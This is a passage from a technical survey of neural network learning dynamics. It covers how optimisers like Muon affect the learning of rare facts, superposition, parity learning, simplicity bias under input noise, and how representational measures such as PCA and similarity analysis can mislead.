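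If each fact had its own coordinate, $G$ would have 0.1 and 0.0001 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and sign descent would treat the two facts equally. How well sign descent removes the frequency factor therefore depends on how the facts are aligned with the coordinates.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning*, proved a general version of this for one-layer memories. In their setup, the question vectors are perpendicular to one another, as are the answer vectors, and the facts come in two frequency groups. They studied a single training step large enough to bring the probability of the best-learned answer close to one. As the number of facts grows, the probability of the worst-learned answer after that step tends to zero under gradient descent, but nearly matches the best under Muon. Under sign descent, which they used in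 place of Adam, either can happen, depending on the vectors.

### The rarest facts in a knowledge task

Wang and colleagues also trained transformers with 160 million parameters to answer questions about 32,768 invented people, such as where they were born or which company employed them. One person had 196,608 training examples, and the number per person halved from each group to the next, down to six each for 16,384 people. The table gives the share of answers with a correct first token for three of the rarer groups. This share measures how well the network memorised the facts, not how well it generalised.

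| Examples per person | Training steps | Muon | Adam | Gradient descent with momentum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96 | 2,000 | 85% | 31% | 16% |
| 96 | 5,000 | 100% | 94% | 31% |
| 96 | 10,000 | 100% | 100% | 42% |
| 24 | 2,000 | 39% | 15% | 12% |
| 24 | 5,000 | 96% | 30% | 15% |
| 24 | 10,000 | 100% | 89% | 29% |
| 6 | 2,000 | 14% | 9% | 8% |
| 6 | 5,000 | 32% | 11% | 8% |
| 6 | 10,000 | 98% | 26% | 13% |

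For people with 96 examples, Adam catches up with Muon by 10,000 steps. For people with six, the network trained with Muon has learned almost everything by then, while the one trained with Adam has learned very little. Adam's accuracy on this group was still rising, so the results show a long delay but not the accuracy it would eventually have reached. A test of the Adam-trained network at 5,000 steps would suggest that it knew almost nothing about the rarest people, although the same architecture could learn nearly all of this information from the same data in 10,000 steps with Muon.

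Muon's advantage comes mostly from the value, output and feed-forward matrices. In a transformer's attention layers, the query and key matrices determine which positions to draw on, and the value and output matrices determine what information to take from them. Feed-forward layers then process each position separately. Wang and colleagues applied Muon to some of these matrices and Adam to the rest. Accuracy on the rarest group after 10,000 steps reached 95% with Muon on the value, output and feed-forward matrices, but only 29% with Muon on the query and key matrices alone.

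Training on ordinary web text gave a similar result. Applying Muon to every matrix in these layers reduced the final loss from 3.92 to 3.57. Applying it to only the value, output and feed-forward matrices reduced the loss to 3.59, while applying it to only the query and key matrices reduced it to 3.89. The query and key matrices have as many parameters as the value and output matrices, so size does not explain the difference between the two pairs. Earlier research had identified the value, output and feed-forward matrices as where transformers store associations between facts, which fits the calculation above.

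### How long the advantage lasts

The advantage can be temporary. Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues (2025), in *How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization*, studied spectral gradient descent, which is Muon without the running sum. Their theory covers a linear model with squared error, in which each class is a cloud of points around its own centre. The centres are perpendicular and lie at distance $\mu$ from the origin, and the noise has variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction. Let $w_k$ be the strength with which the model has learned class $k$, starting from zero. For small steps,

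$$\text{gradient descent: } w_k(t) = w_k^*\left(1-e^{-\eta(\mu^2\pi_k+\sigma^2)t}\right), \qquad \text{spectral descent: } w_k(t) = \min(\eta t,\, w_k^*)$$

Gradient descent learns common classes faster than rare ones, while spectral descent learns all classes at the same rate until each reaches its final value $w_k^*$. That value is the same for both methods, so spectral descent's benefit for rare classes is largest early in training and then fades.

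The final value that both optimisers reach can also be poor for a rare class. In this model it is $w_k^* = \mu\pi_k/(\mu^2\pi_k+\sigma^2)$. With $\mu = 1$ and $\sigma^2 = 0.125$, a class with half of the data ends at 0.8, and a class with 0.1% of the data ends at 0.008. An example at the centre of the rare class would get a score of 0.008 for its own class, while noise typically moves the common class's score by about 0.28. Switching between these two optimisers would not fix this, because the solution that minimises the average loss has this small value for the rare class.

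Vasudeva and colleagues tested how well networks trained with Muon itself generalise to new images. In one dataset, 99% of the training digits appeared in their usual colour, so a network could do well by looking at colour alone. All the optimisers soon reached near-perfect accuracy on digits in the usual colour. On digits in the opposite colour, where relying on colour gives the wrong answer, Muon did better than sign descent with momentum, especially early in training. Muon had a similar advantage on small photographs when the common classes had 20 times as many examples as the rare ones.

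These results may apply to some large models, since *Muon as a Residual Connection* (Huang, 2026) reports that developers have used Muon to train Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V4. But researchers still disagree about why Muon works. Huang lists better learning of rare cases as one of several proposed explanations, along with others based on the curvature of the loss, and cites work arguing that making the singular values exactly equal is not the main reason. The measured advantage on rare facts holds whichever explanation is right, but predicting whether a new model would show it depends on resolving this disagreement.

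### Why rare features are cheap to store

Besides time to learn rare cases, a network needs room to represent them. In the theorem about Muon, every fact has a direction perpendicular to the others, which requires at least as many dimensions as facts. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* that small networks can store more features than they have dimensions by giving them overlapping directions, which they call superposition. The overlap causes interference, since activating one feature also looks like slightly activating others. This does little harm if features are seldom active, because they are then even more seldom active together.

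Their model compresses a list of features $x$ into a shorter vector $h$ and then tries to recover it:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b)$$

Column $i$ of $W$ is the direction that stores feature $i$. The off-diagonal entries of $W^\top W$ measure the overlap between directions, and *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) uses them to show that interference grows as more features share the space. Elhage and colleagues trained the model on five features of differing importance but gave it only two dimensions. When the features were usually active, the network stored the two most important and dropped the other three. When each feature was inactive 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

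We can calculate the trade-off for two features and one dimension. Suppose each feature is independently 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, and the loss is the expected sum of squared errors. The network can store one feature exactly and output the constant $p$ for the other, which gives a loss of $p(1-p)$. Or it can store $h = x_1 - x_2$, with outputs $\mathrm{ReLU}(h)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-h)$. These outputs are right unless both features are active. The features then cancel and both outputs are wrong by 1, so the loss is $2p^2$.

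| How often each feature is active | Loss when storing one | Loss when storing both |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 10% | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| 1% | 0.0099 | 0.0002 |

Sharing is better whenever $p$ is below one third, and at 1% it reduces the loss by a factor of about 50.

Now suppose one feature is common, with probability $q$, and the other is rare, with probability $p$. Leaving out the rare feature adds about $p$ to the loss, while sharing the dimension adds $2pq$. Both amounts are proportional to $p$, so the rare feature's own frequency hardly affects which option is better. Sharing gives the lower loss as long as the common feature is active less than about half of the time. But the rare feature's frequency does determine how much sharing lowers the loss. With $q = 0.1$ and $p = 0.0001$, the loss is only 0.00008 lower than if the rare feature were left out, so the gradient towards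 storing it is very small.

This small gain matters because features compete for space. One dimension has only two directions, so a third feature has to point the same way as one of the first two. If all three features are either on or off and have equal strength, the same value of $h$ stands for two features. The best guess is nearly always the more frequent one, so the rarer one is effectively lost. Spaces with many dimensions have far more room, because the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Even so, *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) found that too narrow a model can leave out some features at the minimum of the loss, even when all the features are equally important. Elhage and colleagues caution that it is very unclear how far their toy-model results extend to real networks.

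Rare features are slow to learn but easy to store, so a network may go on adding them long after its loss has stopped falling noticeably. Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022), in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, observed this in small networks that had to recover 512 features from 64 numbers. When some features were much rarer than others, the number of neurons that responded to only one feature each kept rising well after the loss had levelled off. They attributed the rise to the rare features, which take a long time to learn and make little difference to the loss.

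## Experiments with sharp target functions and decision boundaries

Rare cases produce a weak training signal because there are few of them, but parity produces one even though it matters on every input. Suppose the task is to tell whether two bits contain an odd or even number of 1s. If the first bit is 1, the answer is odd when the second is 0 and even when it is 1, so knowing only the first bit leaves both answers equally likely. With longer parities, any set of bits that omits even one relevant bit is just as uninformative. A network therefore cannot learn parity one bit at a time, with its accuracy improving slightly at each step. *Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) cites theoretical work that identifies this lack of intermediate steps as the main obstacle for gradient descent.

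### How training finds a parity

Training can still find a parity, because relevant and irrelevant bits get slightly different gradients. Write each bit as −1 or 1, so that the parity over a set $P$ of $k$ bits is the product $y = \prod_{i \in P} x_i$. Take a single ReLU unit that starts with equal positive weights on all $n$ bits. While the network's output is still close to zero, the push on the weight of bit $i$ is proportional to

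$$g_i = \frac{1}{2^n}\sum_{x:\ \text{unit on}} y\,x_i$$

Since $x_i^2 = 1$, multiplying $y$ by $x_i$ removes bit $i$ from the product if it was relevant and adds it if it was not. So $g_i$ measures how strongly the unit's activation correlates with a parity of $k-1$ bits if bit $i$ is relevant, and of $k+1$ bits if it is not. The unit is on when most of the bits are 1, and this condition correlates more weakly with parities of more bits, until the parity includes about half of them. Up to that point, $g_i$ is larger in magnitude for relevant bits.

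The table gives the sizes for 21 bits. A batch of 256 random examples adds a sampling error of about 0.044 to each push. The last column gives the number of batches needed to average this error down to the size of the signal.

| Relevant bits | Push on a relevant bit | Push on an irrelevant bit | Batches needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.088 | 0.0046 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.0046 | 0.0008 | 91 |
| 6 | 0.0008 | 0.0003 | 2,900 |
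| 10 | 0.00015 | 0.00012 | 91,000 |

These results show why a few more relevant bits can make an easy problem intractable, but they don't predict training times for real networks, which start with random weights and have many units.

The weights on the relevant bits can diverge from the others long before the output reflects the parity, while the loss barely moves. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak et al., 2022) studied this stage. According to Paren's summary of the results, standard networks learned parities of $k$ out of $n$ bits in roughly $n^{O(k)}$ steps, with an abrupt improvement at the end. While the loss was flat, training gradually amplified the difference between relevant and irrelevant bits. A flat loss is therefore poor evidence that a network is learning nothing, and a sudden improvement in its answers may follow a long period of gradual change in its parameters.

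### When more data makes learning slower

Paren trained two kinds of small network, a multilayer perceptron (MLP) and a transformer, on parities of half of the input bits. Each unit in an MLP takes every output of the previous layer as input. The transformer took the bits as a sequence. Both networks received up to 10,000 updates on batches of 256 examples.

With 8,000 training examples, the MLP reliably learned parities on inputs of up to 16 bits, and with 80,000 it learned them on inputs of up to 22 bits. The transformer also learned parities on 16 bits with 8,000 examples, but it did worse with more. When every batch consisted of new examples, it failed on inputs longer than 10 bits.

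The table shows the transformer's accuracy on 18-bit inputs, where guessing gives 50%. In the longer runs, Paren increased the number of updates with the size of the training set, so that each example came up about 320 times on average. (For 8,000 examples the two budgets are the same, and the small differences come from separate runs.)

| Training examples | 10,000 updates: training | 10,000 updates: test | Scaled updates: training | Scaled updates: test |
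|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | 99% | 54% | 82% | 49% |
| 8,000 | 89% | 76% | 87% | 71% |
| 24,000 | 59% | 55% | 79% | 61% |
| 80,000 | 51% | 50% | 100% | 100% |

With 2,400 examples and 10,000 updates, the transformer memorised its training set but learned almost nothing that carried over to new inputs. With 80,000 examples and the same number of updates, it did no better than chance even on the training set. Ten times as many updates raised its accuracy on those 80,000 examples to 100%, so the model had enough capacity to fit them but needed more training.

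The training data also contained enough information to identify the relevant bits. There are 48,620 ways to choose 9 bits out of 18, and each random example rules out about half of the remaining wrong choices, so thirty examples would almost always leave only the right one. An exhaustive search could find it by checking every choice, but gradient descent has to follow a faint average signal.

It is less clear why extra examples slow the transformer down. Paren suggests that varied data lowers the gradient's signal-to-noise ratio, but does not measure this. Research it cites found that small, repeated datasets speed up training partly through accidental regularities in the sample. With 80,000 examples, the best schedule Paren tried used a tenth of them for the first 90% of training and all of them for the rest, which fits both explanations.

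Paren also argues that the slowdown persists when training time grows with the data. On 22-bit inputs, the transformer reached 90% training accuracy with 24,000 examples but only 77% with 240,000, despite ten times as many updates. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because much of the smaller set's advantage was probably memorisation, which is easier with fewer examples. Test accuracy was 60% with the smaller set and 70% with the larger one.

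The contrast between the architectures is also hard to interpret. The transformer had about 35 times as many parameters as the MLP, a lower learning rate and extra regularisation (penalties and random disruptions meant to prevent memorisation). These choices, as well as attention, could explain the difference. Still, size is a poor guide to what a network will learn for this kind of function. An MLP with about 2,000 parameters learned parities on 18-bit inputs from a stream of new examples, while a transformer with 40,000 parameters struggled with eight bits.

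### Sharp features with easier rivals

There are often several ways to predict the label in a dataset, and a network may learn an easy one instead of the most accurate. Paren built data with one parity that always matched the label and five shorter parities that each matched it 60% of the time. A majority vote among the five weak features is right about 68% of the time, so using them lowers the loss but still leaves many errors.

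With 8,000 examples and 100,000 updates, both networks fitted the training data almost perfectly, but they failed to make proper use of the reliable parity once it involved 10 or more bits, or 14 or more when each weak parity had only two. They could get the remaining training examples right by memorising them. With a stream of new examples, which made memorisation impossible, the MLP improved, but the transformer often did worse and in the hardest cases failed to learn the reliable parity at all.

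The transformer handled unreliable features better. When a single parity matched the label on only some of the examples, the MLP tended to memorise the exceptions, while the transformer was more likely to learn the parity and ignore them. A preference for simple functions can therefore protect a network from noise, but it can also prevent the network from learning a complicated rule.

### Why noisy inputs favour a blunter rule

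Errors in the input have a different effect from errors in the label. In *Trapped by Simplicity*, Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026) computed each label from a clean string of bits, then flipped each input bit with probability $p$ before training. They asked whether a network trained on these noisy inputs would learn the true function and so label clean inputs correctly.

The rule that makes the fewest errors on damaged inputs need not be the true one. Given a damaged string $z$, the best prediction is whichever label is more likely once one has averaged over all the clean strings that could have produced $z$. Write the two labels as −1 and 1, and let $T f(z)$ be the average of $f$ over those clean strings, weighted by their probability. The best rule is then

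$$f^*(z) = \mathrm{sign}\big(T f(z)\big)$$

Averaging over noise blurs narrow regions of a function. Suppose a function of two random bits outputs 1 only on 11, and the input is damaged by flipping each bit independently with probability $p = 0.3$. If the damaged input is 11, the clean input was also 11 with probability $0.7^2 = 0.49$, so 0 is the better guess. The clean input is even less likely to have been 11 for any other damaged input, so the best rule always outputs 0. As $p$ rises from zero, this starts when $(1-p)^2$ falls below one half, at a flip rate of about 29%.

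Peters and colleagues also constructed a deliberately misleading function of eight bits, which outputs 1 when exactly three or four of them are 1. At a flip rate of 20%, the best rule for damaged inputs also outputs 1 when only two bits are 1. The table compares the true functions with these best rules.

| Rule | Errors on damaged inputs | Errors on clean inputs | Average sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
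| 1 only on 11 (true) | 25.5% | 0% | 1 |
| Always 0 | 25% | 25% | 0 |
| 1 on three or four 1s (true) | 38.0% | 0% | 3.5 |
| 1 on two, three or four 1s | 37.6% | 10.9% | 2.6 |

In both cases, the wrong rule scores less than one percentage point higher on damaged inputs but more than ten points lower on clean ones. A developer who tested the network only on data like its training data would see no problem.

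The trap function was designed to separate two possible causes of failure. When the best rule for damaged inputs is much more accurate than the true function, any method that minimises errors will tend to produce that rule. When the two are almost equally accurate, a preference for low sensitivity can determine which one a network learns. Transformers trained on the trap function moved towards the less sensitive rule. LSTMs, older networks that process a sequence one item at a time, also failed, but by memorising the training data.

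Adding a term to the loss that rewarded sensitivity helped transformers learn the true trap function, but only for a narrow range of reward strengths. It failed on another function, the majority of four bits out of 30, for which the best rule was much more accurate on damaged inputs than the true function. This supports the simplicity bias explanation, but only for cases where the two are almost equally accurate on damaged inputs.

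Parity avoids this problem because, if fewer than half of the bits flip on average, an even number of flips is always more likely than an odd number. The parity of the damaged string is therefore still the best guess at the original parity. For an odd number of bits, the majority of the damaged string is likewise the best guess at the original majority. In Peters and colleagues' experiments, the median transformer beat the best of 300 LSTMs on three such majorities at modest noise levels, and transformers succeeded more often than LSTMs on a four-bit parity. Testing only parity and majority would therefore give too favourable an impression.

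For functions chosen at random, the best rule is usually less sensitive than the truth. The average sensitivity of a random function is about $n/2$. Peters and colleagues calculate that, for large $n$, the best rule at flip rate $p$ has an average sensitivity of about

$$\frac{n}{\pi}\arccos\left(\frac{2p(1-p)}{p^2+(1-p)^2}\right)$$

which is $0.43n$ when 10% of bits flip and $0.24n$ when 30% do. In 3,200 experiments with random functions of a few bits, transformers came close to the best possible accuracy on damaged inputs but generally did not learn the true function. Below a flip rate of about 10%, the two rules were usually the same. Natural data may not contain that much noise, and errors that tend to occur together can have a different effect.

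A long trigger is much more vulnerable. The 20-bit trigger from earlier fires only when every bit is 1. If the inputs are random strings and each bit flips with probability $p$, the best rule for damaged inputs never fires once $(1-p)^{20}$ falls below one half, which happens at a flip rate of only about 3.4%.

This result depends on how often the trigger appears in training. Suppose half of the clean examples contain the exact trigger before the same 3.4% of bits flip. A string with only one 0 is then far more likely to be a damaged trigger than a random string, so the best rule fires on it, as it does on any string with up to three wrong bits. With this noise, the best rule ignores a rare trigger and fires too broadly on a common one, so training doesn't reward the original sharp boundary in either case.

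### Abrupt changes in tables of records

Experiments with artificial functions show what can go wrong, but not how often real tasks need sharp boundaries. To study this, Teney and colleagues learned the activation function from each dataset instead of always using ReLU. They represented the function as about 50 adjustable points joined by straight lines, so it could be smooth, jagged or wavy. An inner loop trained a network with the activation function fixed, and an outer loop then adjusted the function to reduce the error on held-out examples. Each round used new starting parameters and a new split of the data, so that the learned function would work for more than one network.

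On four standard sets of small images, networks with the learned activation functions classified images hardly better than networks with ReLU. When the search started from ReLU, it ended at a slightly smoothed version, close to a function that many networks already use. Years of trial and error on image tasks may have led researchers to roughly the right amount of smoothness for those tasks.

Teney and colleagues got a different result when they changed only the form of the output. Instead of choosing among ten classes, the network had to produce the class number as a single value, which they rounded to the nearest class. A handwritten 3 and a handwritten 8 can look alike, but their outputs now had to be five units apart. Here, networks with learned activation functions were clearly more accurate than those with ReLU, and the more accurate networks had higher total variation.

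A more practical test used 16 tabular classification datasets. Ordinary MLPs generally did worse than boosted decision trees, which combine many small trees of yes-or-no questions about single columns. Learned activation functions closed the gap. Giving each column its own learned function before the first layer worked best and sometimes beat the trees.

Teney and colleagues plotted the models' outputs over flat slices through the input space for one of these datasets, on electricity. The ReLU network's output changed most gradually. The network with a learned function for each column had abrupt boundaries parallel to the axes, much like those of the trees. Such boundaries would be expected if the answer depends on whether a particular column crosses a threshold.

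The best level of complexity varied between tables. On some, accuracy peaked at low total variation and ReLU did quite well, while on others accuracy peaked at much higher total variation. Complexity also explains only part of the differences in accuracy. On photographs of house numbers, networks with the same total variation differed in accuracy depending on their activation function, so the search had found some other useful property too. The networks were simple MLPs, so the results do not show how a more specialised design for tables would compare.

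The activation function also affected which of two features a network used. Teney and colleagues made images that combined a handwritten digit with a photograph, either of which was enough to predict the label. A ReLU network relied entirely on the digit, the simpler feature, and did no better than chance when only the photograph was informative. An activation function chosen to favour the photograph made the network rely on it more, but after enough further training the network again relied mainly on the digit.

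### Does a small change have a small effect?

These experiments bear on a dispute about how smoothly networks behave. *Evidence Sets* (2021), a post on the AI safety research website Alignment Forum, collected findings on the kinds of function networks tend to learn. It originally included the claim that a single training update does not change a network's decision boundary dramatically. If that is right, an AI system should not jump from one strategy to a completely different one in a single step.

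A critic in the comments raised adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to change a network's output. If imperceptible changes to an image can change its label, the critic argued, an update that alters every parameter might have an equally large effect. The critic also pointed out that choices are discrete, so a tiny change can reverse the order of two options with nearly equal scores. The post's author accepted the objection and moved the claim to a list of mistakes, but suggested looking for sudden changes in the probabilities that come before a decision.

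Both sides are partly right, because a carefully chosen change can have a much larger effect than an average change of the same size. Suppose an image has 10,000 pixels and a classifier's score is a weighted sum of them, with every weight either 0.01 or −0.01. Each pixel is then changed by 0.01. If the directions are random, the effects mostly cancel and the score typically moves by about 0.01. If each change has the same sign as its pixel's weight, the effects add up and the score rises by 1. If the label changes when the score crosses zero, an image with a score of −0.5 would almost certainly keep its label after the random change, but the chosen change would raise its score to 0.5 and reverse the label.

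This classifier is smooth, since its score changes linearly in every direction. Adversarial examples can therefore arise from many small effects that add up, even without a jagged function, and measurements of total variation between ordinary images may not reveal them.

An adversarial example changes a network's output when the right answer stays the same. This shows that the function is sensitive, but not that the sensitivity is useful or that the network computes a sharp distinction.

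Random changes to inputs can also miss a truly sharp boundary. If we flip each bit of a random input with probability $p$, the chance that the output changes is at most $p$ times the function's average sensitivity. Peters and colleagues use this inequality to explain why simple functions resist noise. For the 20-bit trigger and a flip rate of 1%, the bound is about one in 2.6 million, so a test that uses random changes could run for a very long time without finding the boundary.

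The original claim was about parameters, so adversarial examples are only an analogy here. The direction of an update depends on the training batch, and nobody chooses it to reverse a particular answer. In the kernel calculation, an update on example $j$ changes the output on example $i$ by about $\eta H_{ij} r_j$. When the learning rate is small, this change can reverse a near-tie but moves the underlying score only slightly.

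That calculation is a local approximation, and it can mislead in the case of parity. Hahn and Rofin's theorem implies that, for a transformer that computes parity on very long inputs, even a small random shift in the parameters destroys much of its accuracy. So small parameter changes do not always have small effects on behaviour. The theorem does not show that ordinary updates often have such large effects. Nor do the abrupt improvements on parity, which follow many updates that gradually move the weights towards a solution.

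## Experiments that set a feature's frequency and difficulty

Parity is hard to learn, but a network that has learned it can output it as reliably as the value of a single bit. Lampinen and colleagues used this fact to compare how strongly a network's activations encode easy and hard features once it computes them correctly. They trained networks to output several features of the same input through separate outputs until nearly all the answers on new inputs were right, then measured how much of the variance in the activations each feature explained. Because they generated the data themselves, they could choose how difficult each feature was and how often it was present.

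### An easy and a hard feature in one network

The first network, described earlier, output the value of one bit (the easy feature) and the parity of four others (the hard one). Its input had 32 bits according to the paper's main text and 64 according to its appendix, and the remaining bits were noise. In the main runs, the easy bit appeared in four input positions so that both features took up equal space, but using a single copy gave much the same result. The network had four hidden layers and trained on 4,096 examples with plain gradient descent. It learned both features perfectly in ten runs from different random starting parameters.

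Yet the easy feature explained about ten times as much of the variance in the 64 activations just before the output. It had an advantage from the start, since a linear probe could read it from these activations with at least 98% accuracy even before training. The network learned to output the easy feature almost immediately, but the variance that feature explained kept growing long afterwards, especially while the network was improving fastest on the hard feature. Learning the hard feature therefore increased the difference in variance explained between the two.

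A weak encoding can still give perfect answers because the output weights can compensate for it. Let $d$ be the average difference in activations between inputs with and without a feature, and $w$ the weights of the output for that feature. The feature then moves the output's score by $w \cdot d$. Suppose $d$ has length 3 for the easy feature and length 1 for the hard one, and each feature has to move its score by 6. Weights of length 2 along the easy direction and 6 along the hard direction do this, and give both answers equal confidence. But a disturbance along the hard direction then moves the hard feature's score three times as far as an equal disturbance along the easy direction moves the easy feature's score. This fits the intervention experiments, in which much smaller changes to the activations flipped the network's answers about the hard feature.

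Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, proved that this freedom is very wide in networks with two layers and no non-linear function. Such a network computes $W_2 W_1 x$, and for any invertible matrix $Q$,

$$(W_2 Q^{-1})(Q W_1)\,x = W_2 W_1 x$$

The matrix $Q$ changes the hidden activations $W_1 x$ without changing any output. If two features start with equal variance, multiplying the first one's hidden direction by 10 and dividing the matching output weights by 10 raises its share of the variance from 50% to 99%. Braun and his co-authors illustrated this by choosing weights that arranged the hidden activations in the shape of an elephant, while the network still sorted items into a hierarchy correctly.

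Braun and colleagues also found that noise in the parameters restricts the choice of hidden activations, while noise in the inputs does not. Errors in the second layer's weights do more damage when the hidden activations are large, and errors in the first layer's weights do more damage when the second layer's weights are large. A network that has to withstand both cannot stretch its activations arbitrarily, and they showed that its activations must then reflect the structure of the task. Simulations with non-linear networks agreed with the theory.

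### How much of the frequency effect is arithmetic?

To study frequency, Lampinen and colleagues trained networks to report two easy features and two hard ones. One feature of each kind was present in 50% of the examples and the other in 10%. In 32 runs on a larger dataset of 32,768 examples, the networks reported all four features perfectly, but the rarer features tended to explain less of the variance than common ones of equal difficulty. They suggest this is because a frequent feature in effect receives more gradient updates, so the network learns it earlier.

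Some of this gap would appear even if both features moved the activations equally far. A feature present in a fraction $p$ of inputs adds variance in proportion to $p(1-p)$, as in the earlier formula. This factor is 0.25 for the common features and 0.09 for the rare ones, so the rare feature would explain 36% as much variance as the common one. Only a ratio below 36% is evidence that the network encodes the rare feature more weakly.

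Lampinen and colleagues' measure does not correct for this factor. Comparing the lengths of the difference vectors would show whether the networks also encode rare features more weakly, as would measuring the variance on a test set in which every feature is present half the time.

The effect of difficulty doesn't have this problem, since the easy and the hard feature in the first experiment were equally common.

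### Why the hard feature explains less

One possible reason for the gap is that networks learn easy features first. To test this, Lampinen and colleagues trained some networks on the hard feature alone until they had mastered it, then added the easy one. The hard feature explained more variance at first, but the easy one quickly overtook it. The final gap was somewhat smaller than with simultaneous training, so learning order explains only part of the gap.

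Another reason is that a network can compute a hard feature in several ways, each of which spreads the activity over intermediate steps. In the smallest example, a network must determine whether exactly one of two bits is 1. The table gives the activations of two hidden units in three imaginary networks.

| Input | Network A: "at least one 1", "two 1s" | Network B: "only the first is 1", "only the second is 1" | Network C: copies of the two bits |
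|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 01 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 10 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 11 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Network A gets the answer by subtracting its second unit from its first, and network B by adding its two units. Both networks are always correct, yet the answer explains only a third of the variance in either one. The rest comes from differences between inputs with the same answer, such as 00 and 11 in network A. A linear output from network C cannot solve the task, but it can recover each of the two input bits, which together explain all of the network's variance.

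Lampinen and colleagues looked for such intermediate steps by labelling each input with which of 16 possible patterns its four relevant bits formed, then measuring how much variance these labels explained. This measure includes anything a network computes from those four bits alone. A large gap still remained when the networks had learned both features together. When they had learned the hard feature first, the gap disappeared, and in some cases the hard feature's patterns explained slightly more variance than the other feature's. The researchers conclude that learning order and the variety of possible encodings together account for the gap.

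However, counting by patterns can overstate how much variance the hard feature explains. In untrained networks, which could not yet output parity, the patterns already explained more variance than the easy feature did. Some of the variance credited to the hard feature may therefore come from traces of the raw bits that the network does not use to compute the answer.

*One Bias After Another* (2026) tested reward models, which score the answers of other language models during training, for biases such as a preference for long answers. The test removed the direction that best separated biased from unbiased cases, then checked whether a linear classifier could still tell them apart. For length in one model with 8 billion parameters, the AUROC (the chance that a classifier scores a random positive case above a random negative one) fell from 0.996 to 0.509, where 0.5 is guessing. For more complex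 biases, removing one direction did not consistently help. The paper suggests that the models encode these biases redundantly or through several pathways, which is what one would expect if hard features have more possible encodings. But nobody set the difficulty or frequency of the biases in advance, so other differences between them could also matter.

### Where the pattern weakens or reverses

Without dropout, which switches off random units during training, Lampinen and colleagues found a bias towards easy features with every optimiser they tried. With moderate dropout, fully trained networks that used Adam encoded the hard feature slightly more strongly than the easy one, while those that used plain gradient descent still favoured the easy feature. The reversal came late in training, and the easy feature still dominated when the networks were getting 90 to 95% of the hard answers right.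 Transformers trained on sequences of letters showed no comparable reversal.

Image networks were a more striking exception. Lampinen and colleagues generated pictures of single objects in ten colours, ten textures and ten shapes, and trained networks to report all three properties. Colour is the easiest, because a single pixel can reveal it. Colour explained the most variance in ordinary convolutional networks, but shape explained the most in ResNets, which have residual connections, although these networks also learned colour first and shape last.

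This preference depended on the task. It weakened when the networks had to sort each property into two classes instead of ten. When the pictures also contained two other objects that the networks had to ignore, the ResNets favoured colour and texture over shape. Residual connections alone do not explain the preference, since the networks that processed bits still favoured the easy feature after these connections were added.

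In transformers, the share of variance a feature explained also depended on factors that have little to do with difficulty. Features that the model reported earlier in its output sequence generally explained more variance at the last layer than those it reported later. In a task with English sentences, the identity of a noun explained more than whether it was singular or plural, probably because there were more possible answers. The ranking of features could also differ between layers, so measuring different layers could lead to opposite conclusions. For strings of nested brackets, the maximum depth of nesting explained the most variance at the end of the encoder, the half of the model that reads the input, while the type of the first bracket explained the most just before the output.

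### What principal components and similarity scores miss

Principal component analysis finds the most strongly encoded features first. When Lampinen and colleagues kept only the top two components of one network's activations, the network still reported the easy feature perfectly, but its accuracy on the hard feature was at chance and stayed there until they kept at least four. In plots of the activations, the hard feature first became visible along the third component. It appeared one component later for each extra easy feature that a network had to learn, so with four easy features it appeared only along the sixth. In a model that computes thousands of features, a hard one could first appear in a much later component.

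Barez and colleagues report that in a recent benchmark on language models, principal component analysis did worse than most other methods at both detecting concepts and steering the model's behaviour. It did better in some tests of locating where a model stores information. It also fails because it forces its directions to be perpendicular, whereas features in a model often overlap.

Variance also affects comparisons between networks. Representational similarity analysis calculates the distance between the activations for every pair of inputs, does the same in a second network, and correlates the two lists of distances. Neuroscientists use it to compare artificial networks with brains. For the three networks in the table, each list has six distances. The correlation is −0.79 between networks A and B, which compute the same answer, and −0.32 between A and C, which cannot compute that answer.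 The analysis therefore ranks A as more similar to C than to B.

Trained networks produced the same kind of error. In comparisons by Lampinen and colleagues, two networks that had each learned a pair of parities could look less similar to each other than to a network that reported only single bits. A network trained on both an easy and a hard feature looked very similar to one trained on only the easy feature and very different from one trained on only the hard feature. Using the angle between activation vectors instead of the distance did not fix this.

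*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) proves that, under a stricter definition, representational similarity guarantees similarity on every task that is a fixed function of the input. It defines representational similarity by how well one can reconstruct the whole input from the activations, which is much more demanding than a correlation between distances. Networks A and B would not meet this standard, because A gives 01 and 10 the same activations and B does the same with 00 and 11.

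Other methods of comparison also have weaknesses. *No Universal Winner in Model Selection* (2025) simulated responses from known sets of features and tested which methods could identify the right set. No method was consistently the most accurate, and similarity analysis became markedly less accurate when irrelevant features were correlated with one another. Model stitching feeds one network's activations into the later layers of another and checks whether the combination still works. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) points out that stitching can succeed between networks that rely on different visual cues, and calls the apparent similarity misleading.

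### When a simplified copy fails

Researchers often study a simplified version of a network to understand the original. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, tested whether such a version behaves like the original on unfamiliar inputs. They trained small transformers on strings of brackets, with 20 bracket types nested up to ten deep, in which each closing bracket must match the latest unclosed opening one. The second layer finds this opening bracket by comparing 32-dimensional query and key vectors. The simplified copies kept only the directions of these vectors that were strongest in 1,000 training strings.

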